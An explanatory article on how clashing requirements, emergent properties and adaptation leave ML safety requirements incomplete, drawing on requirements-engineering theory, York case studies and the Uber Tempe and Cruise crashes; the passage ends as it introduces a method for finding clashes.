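# How clashing requirements, system-level properties and changing behaviour leave safety requirements for machine learning incomplete

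## What makes a set of safety requirements complete

Safety requirements are written statements of what a system, or one of its components, must or must not do to keep the risk of harm acceptable. Engineers identify hazards and write requirements for each one. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to harm in some conditions of the world. For example, a car that holds its speed while someone stands in its lane is in a hazardous state, even if the person steps back in time. Designers then build the system to meet the requirements. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the finished system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

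That argument is only as good as the list of requirements it relies on. If the list leaves something out, a system can pass every test derived from it and still injure people. A list is complete if meeting every requirement on it, under the stated assumptions about the world, is enough for acceptable safety.

It is hard to show that a set of safety requirements is complete, and machine learning makes it harder. A learned component, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from written rules. Requirements that are each correct may be impossible to meet together in some situation on the road. A safety property may belong only to the vehicle as a whole, so that no component's list of requirements mentions it. The component, or the people around it, may also change their behaviour after the engineers have finished writing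 the requirements. Explaining these problems requires a more exact definition of completeness.

### The world, the machine and the requirement

The standard account comes from "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997), by the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. Zave sums up the paper as saying that requirements concern only the environment. The University of Waterloo's course glossary, *Terminology*, repeats the paper's two basic terms. The environment is the part of the real world that matters to the project, and the machine is the computer-based thing that developers will build and connect to it.

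Zave and Jackson sort statements by what they describe. A requirement, R, describes the environment as people would like it to be once the machine is running. A domain assumption, D, describes the environment as it is, whatever the machine does. A specification, S, describes how the machine behaves at its border with the environment, and mentions only what the machine can sense or control there. The relation between them is

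D, S ⊢ R

or in words: from D and S together, R follows. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach it as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

In the formula, R can follow from D and S even if D is false. The derivation is then valid but gives no reason to expect R. D and S must also be consistent with each other, because anything follows from a contradiction, including R. So an engineer who has the derivation still needs grounds for believing D, evidence that the machine meets S, and some assurance that R covers every hazard that matters. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a mapping study of the research literature, similarly describes checking requirements for completeness as depending heavily on knowledge of the field in which the system will run.

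Consider a car whose learned pedestrian detector triggers automatic braking. The figures here are only for illustration.

- R: the car does not strike anyone who is crossing the road.
- S: when a person is on a marked crossing ahead and within 40 metres, the car begins to brake at 7 m/s² within half a second.
- D: people cross only at marked crossings, nobody steps out when a car is closer than 25 metres, and the road is dry enough for the brakes to deliver 7 m/s².

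At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, the car travels 7 metres in the half second before braking starts, then needs v²/2a, about 14 metres, to stop. The total of 21 metres is within the 25 that D allows, so R follows.

If someone crosses halfway between two marked crossings, the condition in S is never met, because no one is on a crossing. The car therefore meets its specification even as it drives into the person. Tests derived from S would not have exposed the problem, because they all put the pedestrian on a crossing. The engineers can fix this by strengthening S so that the car brakes for a person anywhere in its path. They can also narrow the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work, to places where D holds, such as a fenced busway.

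A learned detector adds a further difficulty because the developers may never have written D down. If they gathered most of their pictures of pedestrians at crossings, the network may have come to rely on the white stripes to recognise pedestrians. The assumption that pedestrians will be at crossings is then in the data, and rewriting S on paper does not remove it.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) also use this example in the safety case templates they wrote at the British consultancy Adelard for Dstl, the UK defence ministry's science laboratory. They give the belief that pedestrians always keep to dedicated crossings as an example of a false assumption about bystanders, and they advise recording and reviewing such assumptions.

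### From a vehicle hazard to training data

In a real vehicle, engineers get from "do not hit anyone" to the settings of a neural network level by level. The specification of the whole car becomes the requirement that its perception system has to help satisfy. The perception system's specification then becomes the requirement that its own components have to help satisfy, and each step needs its own D.

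In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (2025), Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York worked through one such chain for a system that keeps a car in its lane on a US highway. A learned component finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker estimates how far the car is from the lane centre, and a controller steers. The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at a constant 31 m/s in a lane 3.7 metres wide.

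The hazard is that the car unintentionally leaves its lane or collides with something. At vehicle level, the car must stay within a safe drivable area in all conditions of the operational design domain, with a probability of failure below 10⁻⁸ per hour. For the perception system, this becomes a requirement that the estimated sideways offset not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. When the lane markings disappear from view, the tracker may extrapolate from old detections for at most 0.94 seconds.

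At the next level down, conventional templates produce requirements that are too vague, such as "when lane markings are visible, the lane detector shall output the detected positions". This doesn't specify how accurate the positions must be, or how often and for how long the detector may fail. Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore add slots for the context, the metric, the threshold, the number of inputs over which it applies, the tolerated probability of failure and the confidence in the whole statement. They use this template to write component requirements for misplaced markings, markings reported where none exist, missed markings and long runs of error. From these they derive figures that a developer can train and test against: accuracy of at least 0.889, recall (the share of real markings that the model finds) above 0.910, and precision (the share of reported markings that are real) above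 0.995.

The route to the accuracy figure is worth following, because a domain assumption does most of the work in it. Let p be the chance that the model gets a single frame wrong. If errors in successive frames were independent, the chance of 143 in a row would be p¹⁴³, and the target of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ that the authors set for such a run would tolerate a p as high as 0.86. But errors are not independent, since glare that hides a marking in one frame will usually hide it in the next. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume instead that the failure rate grows by a factor of 1.05 with every frame, and report that p must then stay below 0.027. They do not print the working, but the following product reproduces their number:

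p¹⁴³ × 1.05^(0 + 1 + … + 142) < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

An assumption about how camera errors persist lowers the tolerable error rate from 86 per cent to under 3 per cent. The later factors in the product exceed one, so the result is a cautious rule of thumb and not a true probability. An error rate of 0.027 means an accuracy of 0.973, but the paper settles on 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors. Its reason is that other parts of the architecture and the results of offline validation make up the difference, but it gives no calculation for this. The step may well be sound engineering judgement, but a reader tracing the requirement from hazard to model has to take it on trust.

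Another link in the chain looks even weaker. To keep the offset error within 0.66 metres, the study requires the model's average squared position error to be less than "0.66 m". A squared error is measured in square metres, and a mean of 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is above the perception system's limit. An average also allows much larger errors on individual images. Read literally, this requirement could be met by a model that breaks the one above it. The set of requirements is therefore incomplete, although the study was meant to show how to avoid this. The gap could be found only because the study wrote out the chain of requirements.

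The chain of requirements should continue from the model to the data. The York study leaves requirements on datasets to future work, but it provides a basis for them. It divides the operational design domain into partial domains, such as the same road in sun and in rain, and attaches the performance figures to each. It adds further partial domains until together they cover everything that affects the model. It also records the attributes judged irrelevant, such as air temperature, so that a reviewer can question their exclusion. A requirement on the data might read: "For every partial domain, the test set shall contain enough images of worn markings, labelled to within a few centimetres, to establish a recall above 0.910."

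Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest grouping training and test images by the hazardous cause they represent, so that an auditor can see that the awkward cases are present. They warn that this does not show that the model handles those cases, because nobody can trace a requirement to particular lines of code inside a network.

### Why nobody can fully specify a pedestrian

Lane markings are easy to specify because road authorities define what they look like. People have no standard appearance, and Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in their survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, follow earlier researchers in calling "pedestrian" an inherently unspecifiable concept.

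It is hard to define "pedestrian" in words. "A person on foot" leaves out wheelchair users and children in pushchairs, and it is unclear whether it covers someone walking beside a bicycle. Each patch to the definition brings up new doubtful cases. Even a perfect verbal definition would not specify which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian at dusk, half behind a van. Developers use machine learning for this task because they cannot write that rule themselves.

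Developers supply examples of the behaviour they want from a learned component. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore locate the component's functional requirements in its training data, and compare the data with a MATLAB model from which engineers generate code automatically. The comparison correctly identifies where the behaviour comes from, but it overstates how much the data specify. A MATLAB model fixes the output for every input, while a dataset fixes it only for the images it contains, and training determines the rest in ways that no one wrote down or reviewed. Training data are therefore part of the specification, and an omission in the data is an omission in the requirements. If the dataset has no wheelchair users, the component has no requirement to detect them, whatever the system-level document states.

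Examples can also contradict each other. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same set of web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average agreed with their own earlier labels only 81 per cent of the time. Labellers may be more consistent when marking pedestrians in street scenes, but the experiment shows that a specification made of human labels can contain contradictions without anyone noticing.

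Shahbeigi and Hawkins favour partial specification as a remedy, an idea they take from Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki. Developers specify what they can and rely on data for the rest. A partial specification for pedestrians might include a jointed wireframe of the human body, which earlier detection methods used successfully. It could also include simpler rules, such as that a person stands on the ground, or that a person who was in the road a tenth of a second ago still exists even if the software now classifies her as something else. How much partial specification is enough remains an open question, and Shahbeigi and Hawkins expect that monitoring during operation will have to cover what the specification leaves out.

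As a result, part of S in the formula now consists of labelled images and error rates, so R cannot be strictly derived from it. R can only be supported by an argument that relies on statistics for some steps and judgement for others.

### An argument for completeness

Bloomfield and colleagues provide templates for safety arguments, which consist of claims, the evidence for them, and the reasoning that connects the two. The top claim in the requirements template is that the requirements capture everything needed for the system to be acceptably safe. This claim depends on the requirements being well-defined, complete and valid.

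Well-defined requirements are unambiguous, testable, feasible and free of contradiction. Valid requirements reduce risk to a level that is both tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", the British test under which a developer must adopt any safety measure that is practicable. Complete requirements address every applicable safety issue in every phase of the system's life, including disposal. These properties are distinct because a set of requirements can have one and lack another. For example, a rule that a car must brake within half a second for a person on a crossing is well-defined, but a list containing only that rule is incomplete because it doesn't cover reversing out of a driveway.

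One account divides completeness into three claims. The first is that the requirements cover all identified hazardous situations, shown by a matrix that links each known hazard to the requirements that address it. The second is that they cover safety law, policy and standards, shown by a register of the documents that apply and a check of compliance with each. The third is that they cover other laws and principles that affect safety indirectly, such as data protection, fairness, security and environmental rules. In this account, the three claims are together necessary and sufficient for completeness.

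Sufficiency is the more doubtful half, because a matrix can show that every listed hazard has a requirement but not whether the list is missing a hazard. Finding missing hazards is left to a separate template for hazard analysis. The claim about standards has a similar gap. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a developer may comply with every available document and still be unable to show that the documents cover the right issues. When they wrote, there were few standards for autonomous systems, and those had been little tested in practice. The remaining principles may even work against safety, for example when privacy rules limit the storage of images that would improve a detector. Bloomfield and colleagues foresee formal waivers for such cases. They also concede that nobody can claim completeness with absolute assurance except for trivial systems. They ask instead for qualified reviewers,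 coverage of hazards met in earlier systems, and a justification for each hazard that no further requirement is needed.

The same claims apply one level down, to a learned component. The developer has to understand every way the component can contribute to a hazard, usually through a structured review in which a team works through guidewords such as "too late" or "missing". The developer then has to make sure that the training data, or the rewards and penalties used in training, reflect what the review found.

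The templates usefully allow for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might not hold. The defeaters were collected at two workshops with outside experts. Of the eighteen listed for requirements, six explicitly mention completeness.

| Doubt about completeness | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| No one can identify all hazardous events | Use simulation to look for possible accident sequences |
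| There are no established standards to identify | Follow available good practice and justify departures; analyse risk thoroughly; deploy in a limited way first |
| Requirements may lose consistency in translation from one level to the next | Detailed reviews by people with a broad range of expertise |
| Requirements engineers know too little about machine learning | Bring in machine learning experts at system level |
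| Requirements miss long-term issues such as sensor calibration | Guideword review of the system as deployed |
| Accident investigators will need information | Require logging and a feasible level of explainability |

Most of the responses amount to applying more expertise and looking harder for gaps. This makes gaps less likely but does not show how many remain.

The list has no entry for a clash between two requirements. In two sentences of their discussion of validity, Bloomfield and colleagues name requirements clashes, emergent requirements and adaptive behaviour as matters still to consider, and say that all of them will affect completeness. An emergent requirement is one whose need becomes visible only after a design choice, training, integration or use. Adaptive behaviour is change after deployment, in the learned component or in whoever responds to it. Only adaptation has its own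 template. Bloomfield and colleagues list consistency among the marks of a well-defined requirement and mention interactions between autonomous systems as a possible source of emergent problems, but they give developers no template for arguing that requirements cannot clash or that no more will emerge.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman on North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The automated driving system was in control, with a human operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash to the tenth of a second, using the car's recorded data.

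Uber's software predicted where an object would go from its class and tracking history. Each class could come with a goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, would normally have the goal of following that lane. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal, because the design did not account for people who cross elsewhere. The software could still predict a crossing path for such a person from her measured movement, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never once classified her as one. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

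| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (by lidar, from here on) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between left lane and static |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
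| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before impact. At 44 mph the car needed roughly 40 metres to stop, given its software's limits on braking force and how fast that force could build up, and it was over 100 metres away when the radar first detected her. But the software did not predict that she would keep walking. When it kept the same classification long enough to build up some tracking history, at 3.9 and again at 2.5 seconds before impact, it assigned her the goal of a vehicle or a cyclist and predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane.

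At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. The software was designed to then suppress braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this second began. After the second had passed, the software was to brake up to its limits only if that would still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently, and would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel at 0.02 seconds, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at 7 m/s² from the 1.2-second mark would have reduced the impact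 speed to below 20 mph if the brakes had taken full effect at once, but only to between 30 and 35 mph with the software's limit on how fast braking could build up.

The system reported no sensor or software fault during the trip, and the NTSB says it was designed not to brake in that situation. The machine therefore met S but R failed, which points to a problem in D. The city had put up signs on the median prohibiting pedestrians from crossing there, but D has to describe how people actually behave. Brick paving on the median looked like a footpath, and the NTSB notes that pedestrians regularly cross streets outside crosswalks. Three months later, the city counted 66 people on foot along that stretch in a day, though a nearby concert probably raised the number. Uber's fleet had already driven the same route about 50,000 times without closing the gap in D.

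The design relied on the operator to watch the road and brake in an emergency, and that assumption failed too. She spent about a third of the drive looking down towards her phone, on which she was streaming a television programme. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It also judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or lessen the impact. One missing requirement alone therefore does not explain the crash. The software had a gap, and the safeguard against such gaps depended on operators paying attention, which Uber had the means to check but rarely did.

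The car also had Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between competing commands. In simulations by Volvo, which assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variants of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

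After the crash, Uber changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its class changes, removed the one-second suppression, and permitted hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the new version and reported that it classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself on a case it already knew, and because it had made many changes at once, the test cannot show which of them mattered. The result does suggest that sensors of the same kind would have been good enough with better requirements.

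Uber introduced the suppression of braking because its developmental system raised false alarms, and a car that brakes hard for no reason endangers the people inside it and behind it. The company told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased after it removed the suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. The tests did not show whether the same car at 45 mph could have braked for every real pedestrian without also braking for ones that weren't there.

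## How correct requirements clash in a learned component

By suppressing braking for one second, Uber traded off the requirement to brake for everyone in the road against the requirement not to brake hard when the road is clear. Each is reasonable, but a detector that sometimes confuses children and drifting bags cannot always meet both. Researchers in requirements engineering were studying such clashes long before cars had neural networks, and they have defined them precisely.

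### When requirements diverge

The definition comes from van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998), in *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*. It applies to goals, which state what a system should achieve. A requirement is a goal that one piece of software has to achieve. Goals G₁ to Gₙ are divergent if there is a boundary condition B, a particular combination of circumstances, that meets three criteria. Van Lamsweerde restates these criteria in *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security* as follows, where Dom stands for the known facts about the domain.

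1. Inconsistency: Dom, B and all the goals together are contradictory, or {Dom, B, G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ} ⊨ false.
2. Minimality: if any one goal is dropped, the contradiction disappears.
3. Feasibility: the environment can behave in a way that makes B true.

A pump in a mine gives a simple case. Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues (2016), in *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking*, use a controller with one sensor for high water and another for methane. One goal is that the pump be on when the water is high, because otherwise the mine floods. The other is that the pump be off when there is methane, because a running pump can ignite it. In temporal logic, where □ means "always" and ○ means "at the next moment", the goals are

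□(high water → ○ pump on)

□(methane → ○ pump off)

On most days the controller can satisfy both goals. But if high water and methane occur together, it would have to turn the pump on and off at the same time. Dropping either goal removes the conflict, and both conditions can occur in a real mine, so "high water and methane at the same time" is a boundary condition.

The minimality condition rules out useless answers in which B is an impossible circumstance, which contradicts everything, or simply the failure of one of the goals. It still allows the useless answer "at least one of the goals fails", so Degiovanni and colleagues exclude that explicitly. This exclusion replaces the feasibility condition, as it does in *ACoRe* (2023), a later paper on resolving such conflicts. In their version, B only has to be consistent with the domain facts that someone has written down, so an engineer still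 has to ask whether it can really happen.

A contradiction, where one person wants P and another wants not-P, is the special case in which B is always true. Van Lamsweerde considers contradictions much rarer than divergences. They are also easier to notice, because the system can never satisfy both goals. A divergence can stay hidden for longer, since a pump controller may run for years before water and methane rise together.

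### Why a clash is a gap

The mine pump's list of requirements is incomplete because it leaves out what the pump should do when both sensors trip, even though the pump appears to have one requirement too many.

The omission also undermines the proof that a system is safe. Van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* gives a test for whether a set of requirements is sufficient. Like Zave and Jackson's formula, the test works only if the starting statements are consistent. The pump's statements become inconsistent once B occurs, so an engineer could "prove" both that the controller is safe and that it isn't.

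The same problem affects safety cases. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a standard step in which the developer replaces the claim that a system has some property, such as safety, with the claim that it meets a set of requirements. The developer has to justify this replacement separately. In B, no possible system meets the whole set, so the new claim is false however well the developer has built the machine.

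One way to resolve the clash is to assume that B never happens, for instance because the mine's ventilation clears methane whenever the pump might be needed. The requirements are then complete only if that assumption, which is now part of D, holds. If it is false, it can do the same damage as Uber's assumption about where people cross. The other way is to write the missing rule.

If nobody does either, the system will still do something in B. In conventional software, the order of two lines of code may determine what it does. If the code checks the water sensor first and the methane sensor second, the methane rule probably overwrites the water rule. A reviewer can at least find those two lines, whereas a trained network has no such lines.

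### What safety clashes with

In the mine, both clashing requirements protect people, and the controller has no safe default. A car is in a similar position when it brakes for a person ahead while a lorry follows too closely. Engineers have to weigh one harm against the other, and the written requirements rarely include that comparison.

Clashes between safety and availability, the system's readiness to do its job, are usually easier to resolve, because doing less is often safe. Van Lamsweerde gives an example from a requirements document for San Francisco's BART railway, in which the service at stake is passenger comfort. The control system sends each train a commanded speed. For safety, unless the train is under orders to slow down, the commanded speed may exceed its actual speed by at most f, which depends on the distance to the next obstacle. To avoid uncomfortable acceleration, the commanded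 speed must exceed the actual speed by more than 7 mph. If a train is travelling at 40 mph and f is 5 mph, the commanded speed must be at most 45 mph for safety and above 47 mph for comfort. The two goals conflict whenever f is 7 mph or less. Van Lamsweerde lets comfort give way, and few engineers would disagree.

Availability can't always give way, though. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, says the monitors that restrict an AI system should keep it both effective and safe. If a monitor shuts the system down whenever there is any doubt, people will tend to bypass it and lose its protection.

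When safety clashes with privacy, fairness or law, the developer often has no authority to decide which requirement takes priority. For example, one requirement might be to keep the camera recording of every near miss until an engineer has reviewed it, and another to delete identifiable images of passers-by within 72 hours. If a near miss happens on the Friday before a long weekend, the 72 hours run out before an engineer is back to review the recording. A fairness rule might require equal miss rates for adults and children. If the developer cannot improve detection of children any further, the only way to comply is to detect adults less well, which no safety engineer would accept. A traffic law against crossing an unbroken centre line clashes with the need to steer around someone lying in the lane.

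These labels depend on the system. A false alarm in a factory may only waste production time, but one in an emergency service can lead to deaths.

### Finding fires without raising false alarms

Researchers at the University of York and the Scottish company Craft Prospect met that problem in a system for spotting wildfires from space. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) describes eight small satellites, each carrying a neural network that checks the satellite's images for fire. The network is on board because the link to the ground is slow. A full image takes up 20.4 megabytes, but a text alert takes up only 5 kilobytes, so a satellite can send thirty alerts in about an eighth of a second.

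The safety analysis found two hazards. The emergency services could miss a fire, or they could go to a fire that isn't there. The second is a hazard because crews responding to a false alert may be unavailable for a real one. The requirements are to locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start, detect 95 per cent of visible fires, and raise no more false alerts than the existing service. That service is FIRMS, NASA's satellite fire-alert service, which averages 52 false alerts a month.

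The 95 per cent and the 52 requirements conflict. If a developer makes the network report fainter signs of heat, it will catch more fires but also mistake more hot roofs for fires. A perfect detector would meet both requirements, so the boundary condition has to describe scenes that this network cannot tell apart from fire.

The University of York's *Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*, guidance from the same project, reports that the network found 99.2 per cent of fires in labelled test data and raised no false alerts. But an algorithm had produced the labels, and York warns that it had probably marked fires in some images that contained none. If the algorithm labels a hot roof as a fire, a network that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. The wrong labels therefore hide false alerts and may also inflate the detection rate. When York tested the network on images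 of densely built-up Tokyo, false alerts appeared, and York concluded that nobody should use the system in such places.

The requirement on false alerts also has problems. York justifies the limit of 52 a month on the grounds that performance equal to or better than FIRMS is safe. That holds if the new service replaces FIRMS. If the two run side by side, the emergency services could receive 104 false alerts a month while each service stays within its limit. The requirement for the learned component applies the limit of 52 to "the ML component" without specifying whether this means each satellite's copy. If it does, the eight satellites could produce 416 false alerts a month between them, eight times the limit for the whole service.

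The definition of a false alert is also unclear. Hawkins and colleagues write the requirement in terms of wildfires, while the online guidance refers to visible active fires. An alert for a farmer's controlled burn would be false under the first wording but correct under the second. York accepts that the network can't distinguish controlled burns from wildfires, so the satellite sends a compressed image with each alert for an expert on the ground to judge.

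### How training settles a clash

A developer who has to balance misses against false alarms can put the balance into one number. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost w. Suppose the detector gives a probability p that a person is in the car's path, and that its probabilities are calibrated, so that of all the cases it scores at 0.3, a person is present in 30 per cent. Braking has an expected cost of 1 − p, because it is a mistake only when nobody is there. Not braking has an expected cost of wp. Braking is therefore cheaper when wp > 1 − p, which is the same as

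p > 1/(1 + w)

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, w = 1 and the car should brake when p is above 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, w = 9 and the car should brake when p is above 0.1. When a shape in the dusk has a 30 per cent chance of being a person, the car brakes fully under the second setting and not at all under the first. Every threshold implies a value of w, so a developer who picks one because it gives tidy test results is also deciding, without meaning to, how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

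The weight can also enter earlier, during training. A network learns by adjusting itself to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Common training software counts every example equally unless the developer changes the setting, which amounts to w = 1. If the developer multiplies the loss on pictures of pedestrians by w, a network that would have given the probability p learns to give roughly

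wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w = 9, a true probability of 0.1 becomes a score of 0.5. The threshold in the code is still 0.5, but the car now brakes once the true probability reaches 0.1. Someone who reviews only the threshold will misjudge when the car brakes.

The make-up of the training data has the same effect. Suppose one road image in a hundred shows a pedestrian, but the developer collects a set in which half of them do, because networks learn poorly from rare examples. This multiplies the odds that the network assigns to a pedestrian by 99. At a threshold of 0.5, it brakes when the real probability is just 1 per cent, as if the developer had set w = 99. Whoever chose the balance of the dataset probably did not consider how many false brakings a miss is worth.

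The choice of performance measure does too. The York team rejected plain pixel accuracy for its fire detector because so few pixels show fire. If one pixel in 10,000 does, a network that never reports a fire is 99.99 per cent accurate. The team instead used intersection over union, which divides the area that both the network and the label mark as fire by the area that either marks as fire. This was a sensible change, but when errors are few, a missed fire pixel lowers the score by about as much as a false one. A developer who selects the model with the best score therefore returns to something close to w = 1, although the safety requirements set separate limits for the two errors.

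The data may also contain no examples of the boundary condition, for instance because annotators threw out images they found unclear. The network will still give an output for such a scene on the road. Adelard says that current AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour, and that this makes hazard analysis very difficult. A clash that was settled in training is particularly hard to analyse, because the behaviour looks deliberate but the developer has no record of a decision to review.

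### When no threshold meets both limits

Engineers usually set a limit on each kind of error instead of stating a weight. Suppose the braking detector may miss at most 1 pedestrian per 1,000 encounters and cause at most 1 false braking per 10,000 km. The following test results are invented, and the last column applies the formula above.

| Threshold | Misses per 1,000 encounters (limit 1) | False brakings per 10,000 km (limit 1) | Implied cost of a miss, w |
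|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.43 |

At a threshold of 0.3, the detector meets the limit on misses but breaks the limit on false brakings. At 0.7 it does the reverse, and at 0.5 it breaks both. No value in between meets both limits. Misses rise with the threshold, so only settings below 0.5 can meet the limit on misses, and every setting below 0.5 causes at least two false brakings, which is too many.

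Both limits are correct, and on paper they do not contradict each other. They conflict only because of what this detector can do, which nobody knew when they wrote the limits. The 1998 definition does not fit learned components perfectly. In the mine, B is an identifiable situation in which one of the goals must fail. A single missed pedestrian does not break a limit of 1 in 1,000, so for limits on rates the boundary condition is a pattern of use in which unclear scenes are so common that no threshold keeps both counts low enough. The detector might, for example, meet both limits through a dry summer and neither in November.

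The two limits also use different units, which hides the trade-off they make between misses and false brakings. In a city where the car meets a pedestrian every kilometre, it has 10,000 encounters in 10,000 km, and the limits allow ten misses for every false braking. On a rural road with one encounter every 100 km, they allow one miss for every ten false brakings. Probably no one meant to tolerate more misses than false brakings in the place with the most people.

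A better model would help meet the numerical limits. If a new network halved every count in the table, a threshold of 0.5 would meet both limits exactly, but a stretch of bad weather that doubled the errors would cancel the improvement. Better detection makes unclear scenes rarer, but the car still has to brake or not brake in those that remain, and the requirements don't specify which error is worse. A better model would not help in the mine, because the pump would have to be both on and off even if the sensors were perfect.

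Developers can also move the trade-off to software outside the network. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses an aircraft system that warns the crew when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. The safety assessment limits both the loss of the alert and its malfunction to 10⁻³ per flight hour. The network examines twelve images in succession, and separate software confirms a sign only if the network detects one in enough of them. The assessment sets the learned component a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 5,000, for missed signs.

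A hypothetical network shows how Pai's limits can conflict. It recognises a sign in 80 per cent of the images that contain one and reports a sign in 5 per cent of those that don't. The following figures come from the binomial distribution, which assumes that errors in successive images are independent. Requiring four detections out of twelve misses one sign in 16,000, well within the budget, but raises a false alert in one of every 450 sequences without a sign. If a false alert counts as a malfunction, the limit over Pai's average four-hour flight is 4 in 1,000, and two sequences without a sign are enough to exceed it. Requiring five detections cuts false alerts by a factor of twelve but misses one sign in 1,700, which is over the budget. Any other threshold makes one of the two errors even more frequent. In practice the errors would not be independent, since a sign missed in one image because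 of glare is likely to be missed in the next few.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

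Two main public accounts describe what the software did. The first is the recall report that Cruise filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in November 2023. The second is an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise published in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise paid for the investigation, and much of it concerns what the company told regulators, but its findings about the software are unflattering.

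According to the recall report, Cruise cars in many cases pull out of traffic after a collision to reduce the risk and disruption to other road users. This rule is sound, because a car stopped in a live lane at night risks a second crash and may block an ambulance. The requirement to stay still when someone is under the car is also sound. The two requirements conflict when a collision traps a person beneath the car in a traffic lane, as happened in San Francisco. Either requirement would be easy to meet alone, but the car cannot both clear the lane and stay still.

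Cruise had, however, given some thought to when a car should stay put. According to the recall report, the response depended on the type of collision, and remaining stationary was one of the options. The software mistook this collision for a side impact and pulled the car over. Exponent found that one of the car's side cameras captured the woman's legs, and that the software briefly detected them but did not classify them as part of a person or track them. The design therefore included a suitable response for at least some cases like this one, but using it depended on the car recognising which case it was in.

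A rule for the boundary condition therefore creates a further requirement at the component level. If the car must stay still when a person is beneath it, some component has to detect that person, and developers who train a network on pedestrians standing and walking in front of the car have not required that. According to the recall report, the defect could arise after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. Better perception without the rule would not have been enough either, because a car that detects the trapped person still needs a rule that staying still takes priority over clearing the lane.

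The car could also have responded cautiously without recognising her. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without finding out more. A requirement to stay still after any collision until someone has ruled out a trapped person would cover this case, but it would also leave more cars standing in traffic after minor bumps. Choosing between that requirement and Cruise's design means deciding how many blocked lanes to accept to avoid one dragging, which amounts to choosing the weight w.

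Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and reported that a car with the new version would have remained stationary in the October crash. Like Uber's re-run of the Tempe data, this was the company's own test on a case it already knew. Cruise also estimated that, before the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might have occurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet that drove a million miles a month would meet the boundary condition once every ten months to eight years, so a company that relied on road testing to find it would probably learn of it from an injury.

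## How clashes are found and resolved

Engineers can look for boundary conditions before a fleet meets one on the road. The 1998 paper that defined divergence also gave a method for doing this by hand, called regression. The engineer supposes that one goal has failed and reasons backwards to the circumstances that would make it fail while the other goals hold. The example of a car with a lorry close behind it shows the steps, where ◇ means "at some moment".

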